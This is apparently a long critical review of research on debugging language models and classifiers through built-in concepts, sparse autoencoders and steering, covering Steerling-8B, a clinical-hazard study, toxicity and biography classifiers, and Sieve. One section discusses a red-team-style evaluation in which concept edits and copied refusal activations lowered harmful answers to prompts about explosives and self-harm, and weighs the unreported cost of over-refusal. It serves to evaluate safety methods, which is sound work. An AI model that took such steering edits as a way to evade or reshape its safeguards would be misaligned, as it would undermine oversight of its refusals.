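Nguyen gives the example of the prompt "Things to know before you start". The model continued it with instructions for installing computer games on a Mac until steering moved the text to other subjects. Another language model scored how strongly the text expressed the chosen concept, across 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. Steering raised the average score from 0.02 to 0.78 but lowered the score for writing quality from 1.63 to 1.37.

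Madsen and colleagues compared steering with putting the concept's name and description in the prompt, using 72 concepts and the model from before the steering phases. Steering expressed the concept more strongly (1.07 against 0.91 out of 2), but the writing was much worse (0.97 against 1.59). After mid-training, steering scored 1.25 for expressing the concept and 1.06 for writing quality. These tests measure whether the model writes about a topic, which is close to what the steering losses rewarded. Making a model write about medical risk is a different task from making it recognise a risk it had missed.

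### Suppressing a concept without promoting nonsense

The obvious way to suppress a concept is to subtract its direction. Let a be the dot product of e with a token's weights, so that a is positive for tokens the concept promotes and negative for tokens it holds down. Plain subtraction with strength s gives

new logit = old logit − s × a

When a is negative, this raises the logit. Madsen and colleagues found that subtracting a concept for academic and commercial publishing promoted unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints". Their solution is a ReLU gate, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

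new logit = old logit − s × max(0, a)

The invented numbers below show the effect with s = 2.

| Token | a | Old logit | Plain subtraction | With the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ISBN" | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| "the" | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| "breakpoints" | −1.5 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

Plain subtraction and the gate both stop the model from writing "ISBN". Subtraction makes "breakpoints" the most likely token, while the gate leaves "the" as the most likely. To suppress a concept fully, Madsen and colleagues combine the gate with a negative push at the earlier layers.

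The gate makes the text more sensible but also makes suppression a poor test of a diagnosis. The formula doesn't include the concept's activation, so it lowers "ISBN" by 4 whether the concept was fully active or inactive. Suppression therefore works more like banning certain words than removing a cause. If a harmful answer disappears after someone suppresses a concept, the concept may not have contributed to that answer.

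A cleaner test is to set the activation to zero in the final sum and leave the residual alone, as in the chest-pain example. The released model has a function for overwriting activations, which Basu and colleagues used for their edits. The test should allow "breakpoints" to rise if the concept had been suppressing it, because that suppression is part of the concept's effect.

Guide Labs also describes an operation that copies the whole pattern of activations from a chosen reply. Copying the pattern of "I cannot help with that" onto a request for bomb-making instructions made the model refuse. Because this operation replaces every activation at once, it needs no diagnosis, but it also can't show which concept was at fault.

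### How much runs through the named concepts

The published coverage figure combines known and unknown concepts, so it doesn't show how much of a prediction comes from the known ones. After instruction training, the two together supply 89% of the total size of the contributions, and the residual supplies 11%. According to the release post, switching off the residual had only a small effect on several benchmarks.

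In a test on a smaller model, Madsen and colleagues compressed the unknown concepts' embeddings to save memory and left the known ones unchanged. The combined share fell from about 0.90 to 0.80, which suggests that the unknown concepts matter a good deal. The formula already computes the known and unknown parts separately, so it would be easy to report them separately.

People can name unknown concepts afterwards by looking at the tokens each one promotes most. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) compares known and unknown concepts on a coherence score calculated from the model's internal values. Known concepts mostly scored between 0.35 and 0.45 and unknown ones between 0.20 and 0.30, with a lot of overlap. A language model given the top tokens rated the two groups about equally crisp. Many unknown concepts are therefore probably readable too.

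### Faults the concept layer can't reach

The concept layer comes after the main network, so editing the final sum changes which words the model outputs but not how the network has interpreted the prompt. For example, if the network has classed a patient as safe to wait, the model may still give that advice in other words after an edit makes "rest" unlikely. Steering at earlier layers can change that interpretation, but its effect can no longer be predicted exactly.

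The labels are also limited because nearly all of them describe the topic of a whole passage. A passage warning that chest pain is an emergency could get the same label as one explaining that a certain kind of chest pain is harmless. The concept loss doesn't train the model to separate the two, so the activation may show that a message is about a medical emergency without showing whether the model represents the patient as having one. When the model recognises the topic but draws the wrong conclusion, the concept value may already be correct, and turning it up would only make the model write more about emergencies.

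## What happened when concept edits were used to correct language models

In March 2026, two groups tried to correct Steerling-8B's answers by editing its concepts. Guide Labs reported a large success, while Basu and colleagues found that their own edits did no better than edits to random concepts. The tests were so different that both results could be accurate, and both leave considerable doubt about whether editing the right concept repairs a fault.

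### From 80% harmful answers to 29%

Guide Labs sampled prompts from WildGuard, a safety dataset, on subjects such as explosives, chemical agents, self-harm and manipulation. Steerling-8B gave harmful answers to 80% of them when unedited. Concept edits reduced this to 29% without further training.

The edits were of two kinds, suppression and response steering. Suppression requires someone to identify the concepts that are active while the model writes a harmful answer. Response steering copies the activation pattern of a refusal and doesn't require this step. According to the post's conclusion, a combination of the two reduced the rate to 29%, but according to its caption, "both" approaches did. It is therefore unclear how much suppression achieved alone, which is the figure that matters for debugging.

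If response steering copies the refusal pattern onto every prompt, the model will presumably refuse harmless requests too. Steering only on harmful prompts requires a program that can recognise them, and that program could print the refusal itself, which would block every harmful answer to the prompts it recognised.

The post doesn't report how often the edited model refuses harmless requests. Suppose a service receives 1,000 messages, 20 of them harmful, and applies the edits to all of them. At Guide Labs' rates, harmful answers would fall from 16 to about 6. If the edits also made the model refuse 30% of the harmless messages, it would refuse 294 of them. At 1%, it would refuse only about 10, and the edits would look much better.

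The post also doesn't report the quality of the edited answers. A garbled reply about explosives is harmless, so an edit that damages the model's writing can lower the rate of harmful answers without making the model safer in any useful sense. Steering reduced writing quality in Guide Labs' other tests. The post doesn't report a control with random concepts, which would have shown how much of the fall in harmful answers came from general disruption.

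Guide Labs' comparison with ordinary training is also weak. The company fine-tuned a LLaMA-8B model on 10,000 corrective examples and reports that this helped less than the concept edits. But LLaMA-8B is a different model from Steerling-8B, with different training data and possibly a different tendency to give harmful answers before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning Steerling-8B on the same examples would have been a fairer comparison.

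Nguyen notes that the released Steerling-8B is a base model, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Developers usually teach a model to refuse in later training, so the 80% starting rate mostly reflects the lack of that training. In August, Madsen and colleagues described a version that follows instructions, but they tested its general abilities and interpretability, not its answers to harmful requests.

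Guide Labs says it has "only begun to stress-test" the approach. The result is reasonable evidence that editing activations can make the model refuse more often, but not yet that anyone has found and removed the cause of the harmful answers.

### Missed hazards in 400 clinical messages

Basu and colleagues chose a task in which a refusal doesn't help. The model reads a message from or about a patient and has to identify any hazard, such as an overdose or a dangerous drug combination, and recommend what to do about it. A patient could die if the model misses a hazard, but the model would be useless if it flagged every message.

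The study used 400 messages. A physician wrote 200 of them, and 132 of those contained hazards, which fell into 18 categories. The other 200 were real messages from Medicaid patients, with identifying details removed, and only 12 of those contained hazards. Three physicians labelled each message and settled disagreements by discussion.

Without edits, Steerling-8B detected 51 of the 144 hazards, a sensitivity of 35%. The researchers tried to raise this by overwriting concept activations. For each message, they picked the 20 concepts whose average activation differed most between hazards the model had detected and hazards it had missed, leaving that message out of the calculation. They tried setting these concepts to five values between 0 and 1, and to more natural values taken from each concept's range when the model detected a hazard.

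The table shows results on the 132 hazards in the physician-written messages. The model detected 47 of these hazards before any edit, so the last column can be calculated from the other two.

| Edit | Misses corrected (of 85) | Correct detections lost (of 47) | Hazards detected afterwards (of 132) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 47 |
| Hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 | 25 | 39 |
| Hazard concepts set to the top of their natural range | 19 | 24 | 42 |
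| Random concepts set to 0 | 26 | 29 | 44 |

Basu and colleagues report that setting the hazard concepts to 0 worked best of the five fixed values, which is odd if the concepts represent danger. One explanation is that they ranked concepts by the size of the difference in activation and ignored its direction, so the 20 they chose could include some that were more active when the model missed a hazard. Setting all 20 to 1 would then push the model both toward and away from detecting hazards.

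The difference between editing hazard concepts and editing random ones was not statistically significant (p = 0.84), and slightly more hazards were detected after the random edits. This experiment therefore gives no evidence that choosing concepts by their link to hazards helped.

### How much of the change was chance

The table shows that more than half of the model's correct detections were lost after the edits, but Steerling-8B may have changed many of those answers anyway. In the baseline run, the software sampled each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so running the same message twice could produce a detection one time and a miss the next. Basu and colleagues don't report a second unedited run, which would have measured how often answers changed without edits.

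The researchers' random-concept edit probably changed almost nothing. In a typical message, only about 27 of the 33,732 known concepts had an activation above 0.01. If the researchers drew 20 random concepts, as they did for the hazard edits, the chance of including any of those 27 was under 2%, so the edit nearly always set values to zero that were already close to zero.

If a model flagged a third of hazards at random on each run, regardless of the message, a second run would by chance "correct" about 28 of its 85 misses (a third) and "lose" about 31 of its 47 detections (two-thirds). The random-concept edit corrected 26 and lost 29.

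Steerling-8B's answers were not completely random. It had detected seven of the nine paediatric emergencies and none of the ten messages about conflicting medication lists. With the hazard concepts set to 0, it detected 47% of the hazards it had detected before and 20% of those it had missed, so its first answers partly predicted its second. But the hazard edits changed fewer answers (42) than the random edits did (55). The hazard edits may therefore have had very little effect of their own, and a disruption rate of 53% is not good evidence that they were harmful.

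Another possibility is that the function for overwriting activations has a side effect regardless of the concepts selected. An unedited rerun and a run that overwrote each activation with its existing value would distinguish this from chance. Both would add little compute to the 3,200 Steerling-8B runs already in the study.

### Whether Steerling-8B could do the task at all

The comparison with random concepts tests whether the edits worked, but it can't show why they failed. The most likely reason is that Steerling-8B could barely tell hazards from harmless messages to begin with, so the edits had little ability to restore. It flagged 35% of the hazards and 30% of the harmless messages. On the real patient messages, both figures were 33%, which is what a model would score by flagging a third of messages at random.

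This is not surprising for a base model given a page of instructions, whereas Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, the model it was compared against in the study, had been trained to follow instructions. Steerling-8B is also weaker than some other models of its size. Madsen and colleagues report that it answered 46% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, compared with 65% for LLaMA 3 8B.

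The edited concepts had an average activation of 0.053 when the model detected a hazard and 0.051 when it missed one. If the concepts barely differ between success and failure, changing them from one value to the other cannot turn a failure into a success. The concepts may well have correctly indicated a medical emergency in both cases.

Basu and colleagues give a different explanation. They found that 99.92% of concept activations were below 0.01, and conclude that the concepts contribute almost nothing to the model's output. That doesn't follow, because the few active concepts could still matter a great deal. Steerling-8B uses at most 32 known concepts for each token by design, so nearly all the others should be off. This is more surprising if one mistakenly believes that the whole library is medical. It has thousands of concepts for subjects such as video games, so a message about chest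 pain should leave most of it inactive.

The scoring adds further doubt. A program counted a reply as a detection if it contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". It missed "contact the patient's healthcare provider", a natural reply to the care coordinator the model was supposed to be advising. It would have counted a reply that said there was no need to call 911 as a detection. The physician-written hazards also included 21 about privacy, where a sensible reply might contain none of the listed phrases.

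A refined version of the program raised Steerling-8B's sensitivity from 35% to 43%, but the model then flagged 33% of harmless messages, so it was still close to guessing. For Qwen, sensitivity rose from 45% to 73%. Basu and colleagues argue that their scoring doesn't bias the estimated effects of the edits because they used the same method before and after. This seems too generous, since if about half of Qwen's 79 "misses" were detections worded differently, an edit could "correct" one just by changing "the patient's provider" to "your provider".

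Basu and colleagues' results don't show how Madsen and colleagues' steering would do on missed hazards, because the two methods edit different parts of the model. Basu and colleagues changed activations in the final sum, much like the suppression Nguyen described in February, while steering changes the internal state at earlier layers.

The obvious next experiment is to repeat the study with the instruction-following version of Steerling-8B, provided that it can do the task better than chance. That version may respond less well to steering, though. When Madsen and colleagues trained it to follow instructions, they left out the losses that had taught the model to respond to steering, and they don't report how well it responds afterwards.

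Other researchers have used Steerling-8B only for diagnosis. In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026), they added examples to the prompt that encouraged an action-oriented, procedural style, and measured how each concept's share of the output changed as the answers became more overconfident. Steerling-8B is well suited to this comparison because its list of concepts is the same before and after the prompt changes. But a concept whose share rises with overconfidence may be a symptom of it rather than a cause. Suppressing that concept and measuring overconfidence again would test this.

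### Three other methods on an ordinary language model

Basu and colleagues tried three post-hoc methods on Qwen, which has no built-in concepts. Qwen was a better subject because it detected 65 of the 144 hazards under the original scoring and flagged only 16% of the harmless messages.

The researchers first measured how much information about hazards Qwen's internal values contained. At each of its 28 layers, they trained a probe to separate hazards from harmless messages. The best probe had an AUROC of 98.2%, which is the chance that it ranks a random hazard above a random harmless message. Qwen's answers had a sensitivity of only 45%, so the researchers describe a 53-point gap between the information inside the model and its answers.

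The gap is probably real, but its reported size is misleading. It was calculated by subtracting a sensitivity from an AUROC, which are different measures, and the refined scoring alone cuts the difference to 25 points. The probe may also have had an easier task than Qwen. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless messages came from real patients. A probe that detected only the source of a message would classify 80% of them correctly and have an AUROC of about 83%.

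The best probe was right 96% of the time, so it must have picked up more than the source. But a probe on the first layer, before the network had done much processing, already had an AUROC of 96%, so much of the information may lie in the wording of the messages. A classifier that only counted words might do nearly as well without revealing any hidden medical knowledge.

The researchers then tried to correct Qwen's answers by changing its internal activations. With a sparse autoencoder, they found 3,695 features associated with hazards and set the top 20 to the levels they had when Qwen detected a hazard. This changed none of its answers, even at double strength.

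Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the edit, but a faulty test is at least as likely. They trained the SAE on only 62,662 tokens, all from the same 400 messages, and it used an average of 1,455 features at once, although an SAE is meant to use few. The procedure also replaced Qwen's internal values with the SAE's imperfect copy, which alone should have changed some wording. Because the edit had no effect on any output, it may never have reached the model's computation.

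The next method started with the logit lens, which translates the values at each layer into the words the model would be most likely to produce if it stopped there. Words such as "911" and "emergency" never ranked near the top. Even at the last layer, their average rank was about 13,000 out of 152,000 for hazards that Qwen detected. These low ranks are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers checked only the point where the reply begins, and few replies begin with "911".

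The lens did show that detected and missed hazards differed most at layer 22. The researchers therefore calculated a direction there:

direction = (average state for detected hazards − average state for missed hazards) / length of the difference

The method called activation patching in the paper adds a multiple of this direction to Qwen's internal state, to push a missed hazard towards the pattern of a detected one. The remaining method, the truthfulness separator vector (TSV), uses the same formula at layer 23, so the two are effectively one method tried at neighbouring layers.

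| Edit to Qwen | Strength | Misses corrected (of 79) | Correct detections lost (of 65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 1 or 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Activation patching | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Activation patching | 5 | 16 | 5 |
| TSV | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| TSV | 10 | 19 | 4 |
| Random direction | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Random direction | 5 | 3 | 9 |

At low strength, both versions did no better than a random direction. At high strength, they gained more detections than they lost. The strongest TSV edit raised detected hazards from 65 to 80 (56%). At strength 5, a random direction made Qwen worse, while the TSV added ten detections overall, so the direction seems to matter. The researchers ran out of computing time before they could test a random direction at strength 10.

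This is the best correction in the study, but it does not show that the model was repaired. Basu and colleagues calculated the direction from the same hazards on which they tested it, so the result may not carry over to new messages. Their comparison also counts only hazards. A direction that points towards "detected" might make Qwen more likely to flag any message, which could be checked using the 256 harmless messages.

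The paper's title claim that these methods "cannot correct language model errors" is broader than the evidence. The study also does not show that built-in concepts are worse for correction than post-hoc methods, because Steerling-8B and Qwen differed in training and in how well they could initially do the task.

### Deleting "overpriced" from a review classifier

A better test would start with a language model that is already good at its task. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues built such text classifiers in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024). Their model for Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops predicts whether a review is positive or negative from a weighted sum of 248 concepts. It was 98.1% accurate, compared with 97.8% for an ordinary fine-tuned model.

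The researchers then deleted the concept "overpriced" because what counts as expensive varies between people and places. In one review, a customer praised the lobster tails but complained about the price. After the deletion, "amazing flavors" and "generous portion sizes" had the most influence on the prediction, which changed from negative to positive.

In the test set, 2,726 reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate language model, using the review text rather than the original model's concept values, judged that 2,162 of them (79%) clearly expressed the idea of being overpriced. This is decent evidence that the deletion mostly affected the intended reviews.

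The experiment doesn't show that the new answers are better. The standard Yelp test set has 38,000 reviews, so a model with 98.1% accuracy gets about 740 of them wrong. Even if the deletion had corrected all of those errors, it would also have turned nearly 2,000 correct answers into wrong ones, judged by the original labels. Those labels are arguably the wrong standard, since the edit was meant to stop the model from counting complaints about price. But then the test needs new labels from people who judge each review without considering price.

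The other 564 changed reviews may have a more specific cause. Sun and colleagues generated a list of concepts for each class, then set a concept's training score to zero for every review in a different class. If "overpriced" was on the list for negative reviews, its training score was zero for every positive review, even one that complained about the price. This step raised accuracy by about 3.5 points on average over four datasets, but it also built concept leakage into the training labels, because "overpriced" came to mean something closer to "overpriced, and the customer was unhappy". Deleting the concept therefore also removes some information about the customer's general unhappiness.

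In the same paper, Sun and colleagues describe a version that writes text, built on Llama 3 8B. To keep the unnamed variables from duplicating the named ones, they trained a small classifier to recover the concepts from the unnamed variables, and simultaneously trained those variables to make the classifier fail.

Researchers turned up one concept at a time and checked whether the model wrote about it. With 14 subject categories, it did so 76% of the time after extra training, compared with 21% without it. With four categories of news, the figures were 85% and 52%. Steerling-8B's independence loss has the same purpose as the extra training but penalises only linear correlation. The extra training is the stronger method, but it may be hard to extend from 14 concepts to 33,732.

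The researchers also built a chatbot with four named variables. Two indicate whether a request is harmful or benign, and two make the reply toxic or benign. The chatbot classified 99.96% of test requests correctly, and its replies followed the chosen setting 91% of the time. For debugging, the variables can flag harmful requests and control the tone of replies, but they don't help explain why a particular reply was harmful. The researchers don't compare the chatbot with a separate filter that blocks the same requests.

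### Making a toxicity classifier less sensitive to identity

Toxicity classifiers have a well-known fault closer to the waterbird problem. Comments that mention a group, such as a religion or a sexual orientation, are often abusive in the training data, so a classifier may treat a harmless mention as a sign of toxicity. Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, tried to reduce this fault in a model whose concepts come from several layers of a language model. The model learns the concepts itself during training, and other language models suggest names for them afterwards.

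The researchers froze the whole trained classifier and added one adjustable multiplier, or gate, for each concept and label:

new score = sum of (concept value × weight × gate) + bias + small correction

A gate of 1 leaves a concept's contribution unchanged, and a gate of 0 removes it. The gates were trained to preserve the original predictions while reducing false alarms on comments that mention an identity. Training also penalised changes in the score when one identity was swapped for another in the same sentence. The table gives averages over five training runs.

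| Measure | Better if | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in score when the identity is swapped | Lower | 0.448 | 0.236 |
| Ranking toxic comments without an identity above harmless ones with one | Higher | 0.905 | 0.934 |
| Ranking toxic comments with an identity above harmless ones without one | Higher | 0.970 | 0.951 |
| Ranking toxic above harmless among comments that mention an identity | Higher | 0.895 | 0.892 |
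| F1 score for toxicity | Higher | 0.708 | 0.698 |
| Calibration error (how far the probabilities are from the true rates) | Lower | 0.279 | 0.315 |

On a test set of about 180,000 comments, the gates nearly halved the effect of swapping identities, though the researchers also report that F1 fell by one point. The smaller effect of identity swaps is the clearest measured reduction of a specific fault among these language-model experiments.

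The pattern in the middle rows suggests that the gates lowered the scores of all comments that mention an identity, relative to other comments. Fewer harmless comments in this group now look toxic, but more toxic ones are missed, and the classifier got no better at telling the two apart. If the original fault was an unfair penalty for mentioning an identity, reducing that penalty is a sensible repair. The second and third rows are also closer together than before, which suggests that the gates reduced the penalty without reversing it.

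However, training chose the gates automatically, without a person diagnosing anything. The researchers emphasise that they didn't select identity concepts by hand or use the concept names. Similar gates on the unnamed values of an ordinary classifier might work just as well, so the concepts can't be credited without that comparison.

In another test, Ranjbar and colleagues compared removing the concepts that contributed most to a correct "toxic" prediction with removing the same number of random concepts. Removing the top contributors lowered the prediction's probability by 35 percentage points on average, while removing random concepts lowered it by 0.3 points. This confirms that the classifier uses its concepts. But the top ten concepts held about 96% of the total activation, so most random concepts had almost no activation to remove, much as in the Steerling-8B study. A stricter control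 would remove random concepts that were as active as the chosen ones.

*Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) also combines automatic adjustment with parts that people can inspect. Its models, with up to 1.6 billion parameters, build each prediction from a residual and a few learned prototypes, each close to a group of similar passages in the training data. Calibrating how strongly the prototypes count raised accuracy on standard benchmarks by about three points, and the researchers could trace the corrections to those groups of passages. They also report removing unwanted behaviours by suppressing chosen prototypes, with no measurable loss of writing quality.

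This result is promising because the correction reportedly improved accuracy and didn't just change the subject. But several of the researchers work at Guide Labs, so it isn't an independent test of the company's approach. Some of these models are also up to 2.5 points less accurate than ordinary ones, which is about the size of the gain. Calibrating an ordinary model's final layer on the same data would show whether the prototypes made the correction possible or only made it easier to trace.

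## Whether the same faults can be fixed without built-in concepts

Calling a model "more debuggable" implies a comparison with some other model. Researchers could fix the waterbird problem in ordinary networks before anyone tried to fix it with concepts.

### Repairing an image classifier without names

Sagawa and colleagues' worst-group training needs a background label for every image. *Just Train Twice* uses a network's mistakes instead. A developer trains a network, collects the training images it gets wrong, and trains a second network with those images counted many times. If the first network relies on backgrounds, most of the images it gets wrong show birds on unusual backgrounds, so its mistakes can stand in for the missing labels. Suppose 95 waterbirds are on water and five are on land, and the first network misses one of the 95 and four of the five. If each missed image counts 25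 times, the birds on land go from 5% of the total weight to 46%.

Learning from Failure, a related method, trains two networks side by side. The developer encourages the first to rely on whatever is easiest to learn. Each image's weight in training the second is then

first network's loss / (first network's loss + second network's loss)

An image with losses of 2 and 0.5 gets a weight of 0.8, while one with losses of 0.1 and 0.4 gets 0.2.

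In 2022, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed an even simpler repair called last-layer retraining. They keep all of the trained network except its last layer, and fit a new last layer on a smaller set of images in which every combination of bird and background is equally common. If the toy bird classifier were refitted on equal numbers of all four combinations, the sea would no longer predict the answer, so its weight would fall to about zero. Deleting "sea background" by hand and refitting the constant gives the same result. Last-layer retraining works without a named concept but requires some images with known backgrounds.

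Enouen and Galhotra compared CBDebug, their concept-based repair, with the first two of these methods. They ran all three on PIP-Net, the patch network, and measured worst-group accuracy.

| Repair | Uses people's choice of concepts? | Waterbirds | Cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 71.9% | 52.4% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 71.7% | 51.9% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 75.4% | 56.0% |
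| CBDebug, reweighting alone | Yes | 74.2% | 56.1% |
| CBDebug, full method | Yes | 79.4% | 57.3% |

The full method did best, although its lead over Learning from Failure on cats and dogs was well within the variation between sessions. Weights based on people's judgement did no better than those Learning from Failure calculated automatically. The advantage appeared only with augmentation, which pastes patches of the rejected concepts into typical images. A list of difficult images wouldn't be enough for that step, because it doesn't identify which patches to paste.

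The comparison may be slightly unfair to the automatic methods. Enouen and Galhotra chose settings by average accuracy, since choosing by worst-group accuracy would require the group labels these methods are meant to avoid. A method that gives up some average accuracy to help the worst group scores worse by that measure, which could be why Just Train Twice brought no improvement.

More importantly, none of these repairs ran on an ordinary network. Sagawa and colleagues' network reached 86.0% on Waterbirds with labelled backgrounds, compared with CBDebug's 79.4%, but the networks differ, so the gap can't be attributed to the method. Last-layer retraining is also missing, even though CBDebug does something similar when it repairs a post-hoc CBM by refitting only the final weights. A useful control would be to refit the last layer of the same CLIP network directly, without first reducing its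 information to 10 to 30 concepts.

Enouen and Galhotra think the main benefit of expert choice is control. Automatic methods rely on a network's mistakes to reveal the shortcut, but networks also make mistakes on blurred or mislabelled images, and these images get extra weight too. An expert can keep a background concept that will be reliable where the model is used, for example if the camera is fixed above a lake. They can also delete a legitimate concept to see what the model would use instead.

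Built-in concepts might also prevent part of the fault. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of scene, such as a forest path, then swapped the scenes around in the test images. A standard network got 62.7% of the species wrong, compared with 48.2% to 49.6% for CBMs. They attribute the difference to many species sharing a concept such as "black wing", so the model learns it against many backgrounds and no single background predicts it.

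This is one of the few direct comparisons on the same fault, and the CBMs clearly did better. But nobody debugged either model, and the standard network wasn't trained to avoid shortcuts. The benefit also depends on species sharing concepts. In Waterbirds, if only waterbirds have webbed feet, the background predicts "webbed feet" as well as it predicts the answer. Koh and colleagues don't expect an arbitrary list of concepts to make a model more robust.

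### Looking for the concepts afterwards

A developer who wants named concepts can also use probes to look for them in a network that has already been trained. Koh and colleagues found that probes on a standard network predicted concepts less accurately than their CBMs did. On the knee X-rays, the best probes had a root-mean-square error of 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the CBMs, and their correlation with the radiologists' grades was 0.72, compared with 0.84. On birds, the average F1 score was 0.77 for the probes and 0.92 for the CBMs. Koh and colleagues also probed a network designed to explain itself without preset concepts, and the error on X-rays was again 0.68.

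So if the developer already knows which concepts matter, training the model on them gives more accurate readings than a probe does. This isn't surprising, since the concept labels shaped most of the CBM but only the last step of a probe. Probes can still read concepts well. In Basu and colleagues' study, a probe on Qwen separated hazards from harmless messages almost perfectly, but correcting the answers was difficult.

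### SHIFT: removing gender from a biography classifier

SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming) is a well-known method for repairing an ordinary language model. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Sparse Feature Circuits* on an extreme version of the waterbird problem. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. Reweighting can't fix this because the data contain no male nurses or female professors to give extra weight to.

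The classifier used the internal values of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The researchers broke these values into features with sparse autoencoders and estimated how much each feature affected the classifier's answers, which left 67 features to examine. For each one, they read the passages that activated it most and checked which words became more or less likely when they removed it. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to the task, including some that promoted female-associated language, and set those 55 to zero. As an optional last step, they trained the classifier further on the same biased biographies.

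They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column shows how often its answer matched the person's gender, so the ideal is 50%.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probe | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
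| 55 features removed, chosen using balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 features removed, chosen by people (SHIFT) | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT with further training did nearly as well as a classifier trained on balanced data. Its classifier didn't relearn the shortcut when trained on biased data, unlike the post-hoc CBM that replaced "sea" with "water". The researchers had removed the features inside the language model, which presumably left too little information about gender for the classifier to use.

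This is a rare comparison between the two approaches because it includes a concept bottleneck probe. Much like a post-hoc CBM, the probe classifies each biography using only how similar the model's representation is to each concept in a list. SHIFT scored eight points higher than the probe on the worst group, even without further training. But the probe was added to a finished language model, so the result doesn't show how a model trained around its concepts would have done.

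Marks later learned that he could roughly match SHIFT's results by deleting gendered words from the biographies. SHIFT did work, but it fails the last condition for a demonstrated repair because a simpler method would have been enough. A shortcut that doesn't depend on particular words, such as a difference in writing style between two sources, would be a better test of whether SHIFT is needed.

Other researchers repeated the experiment in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024), using Pythia-70M and the larger Gemma-2-2B, with a language model judging the features instead of a person. Removing features improved the biased classifier on both models. A single autoencoder of a newer type was enough, whereas the original experiment used autoencoders at many places in the model.

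*SAEBench* (2025) turned SHIFT into an automated benchmark, and researchers still use it to compare autoencoders, for example in *Aligned Training* (2026). But the benchmark selects features with a probe trained on labels for the spurious signal, such as gender. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) also replaces the human judge with labelled, balanced data. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) does something similar for images, removing features that are more active when the spurious attribute is present. These are reasonable ways to test whether an autoencoder separates two concepts, but they are less informative about debugging, because SHIFT's main advantage was that it needed no such labels. A developer who has those labels could use worst-group training or last-layer retraining instead.

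### Sieve: a fault that a company ran into

Researchers planted the fault in SHIFT, but the one in Sieve came from a company, Benchify, which used language models to write software tests. Benchify wanted the tests to avoid regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text, because tests that used them were more likely to raise false alarms. The model kept writing them anyway. Emphasizing the rule more in the prompt made the model fail to follow other instructions. The company had also tried having a second model rewrite the answers.

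Tilde Research's *Sieve*, a collaboration with the researcher Adam Karvonen published in December 2024, edits SAE features that respond to regular expressions. It compares these edits with steering vectors, calculated from contrasting examples, and with directions found by trained probes. The researchers generated 200 answers for each method and checked general knowledge with MMLU. They report that the SAE methods offered the best trade-off between controlling the model's use of regular expressions and preserving its other abilities. The best approach was a conditional edit, which pushes a feature down only when it is active.

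The repair took little computing. According to the model card *sieve coding*, training the autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B took a billion tokens of code-related text and about nine hours on an A100 processor. But these autoencoders are too specialised for general use.

Sieve is better evidence than most for SAE-based repair, because somebody wanted the fault fixed and had already tried the obvious alternatives. But the comparison left out rejection sampling, in which an ordinary program checks each answer for regular expressions and the model generates a new answer if there are any. This could well have worked. Benchify also hadn't put the repair into production, so it is unclear how well it would have worked in daily use.

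Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, count Sieve as a success, although they mistakenly describe it as promoting regular expressions. They still conclude that current SAE edits aren't reliable enough for debugging. An edit may affect several behaviours at once, or work on one input and fail on a similar one. They cite a feature for refusing requests that was found in chat conversations but didn't carry over to ordinary web text.

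Simpler methods also compete well. On *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering two Gemma models, prompting beat every other method and fine-tuning came second. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that the benchmark underestimated SAEs. They find that SAEs nearly match an efficient form of fine-tuning when researchers use supervision to choose and label the features. This is useful for steering, but it again requires labelled examples of the concept.

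### When the fault has no obvious name

Gender bias and unwanted regular expressions are easy to describe. Edits have done much worse when the fault is simply that a model gets questions wrong.

Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, looked for SAE features that predict errors in two small Gemma 3 models. They used eight multiple-choice datasets on subjects such as science, medicine and common misconceptions. Feature values at the end of the prompt predicted errors moderately well, with an AUROC of about 0.72. Many of the features tracked something other than errors, such as the letter of the correct option or the wording of the prompt. After filtering out the worst of these and checking whether the rest pushed towards particular answers, the researchers had 55 features left to test.

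They edited one feature at a time on test questions where it was highly active. When they edited the text of the question or the options, 0.189% of the wrong answers became right, compared with 0.058% for random active features, so the choice of feature made a difference. But across every version of every edit, they corrected 35 answers and spoiled 36.

Using features with stronger effects on the model didn't help much either. The researchers adapted an earlier method, HalluSAE, whose features shifted the model's preference between answers about 11 times as far as the researchers' own features did at the end of the prompt. The adapted method corrected five wrong answers but made nine correct ones wrong.

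This study changed only one feature, while SHIFT removed 55 at once, so combining features might work better. But wrong answers about medicine and history probably have different causes, and there may be no single feature for "being wrong" to remove. Built-in concepts would have the same problem, because a list of topics doesn't include every way of getting them wrong.

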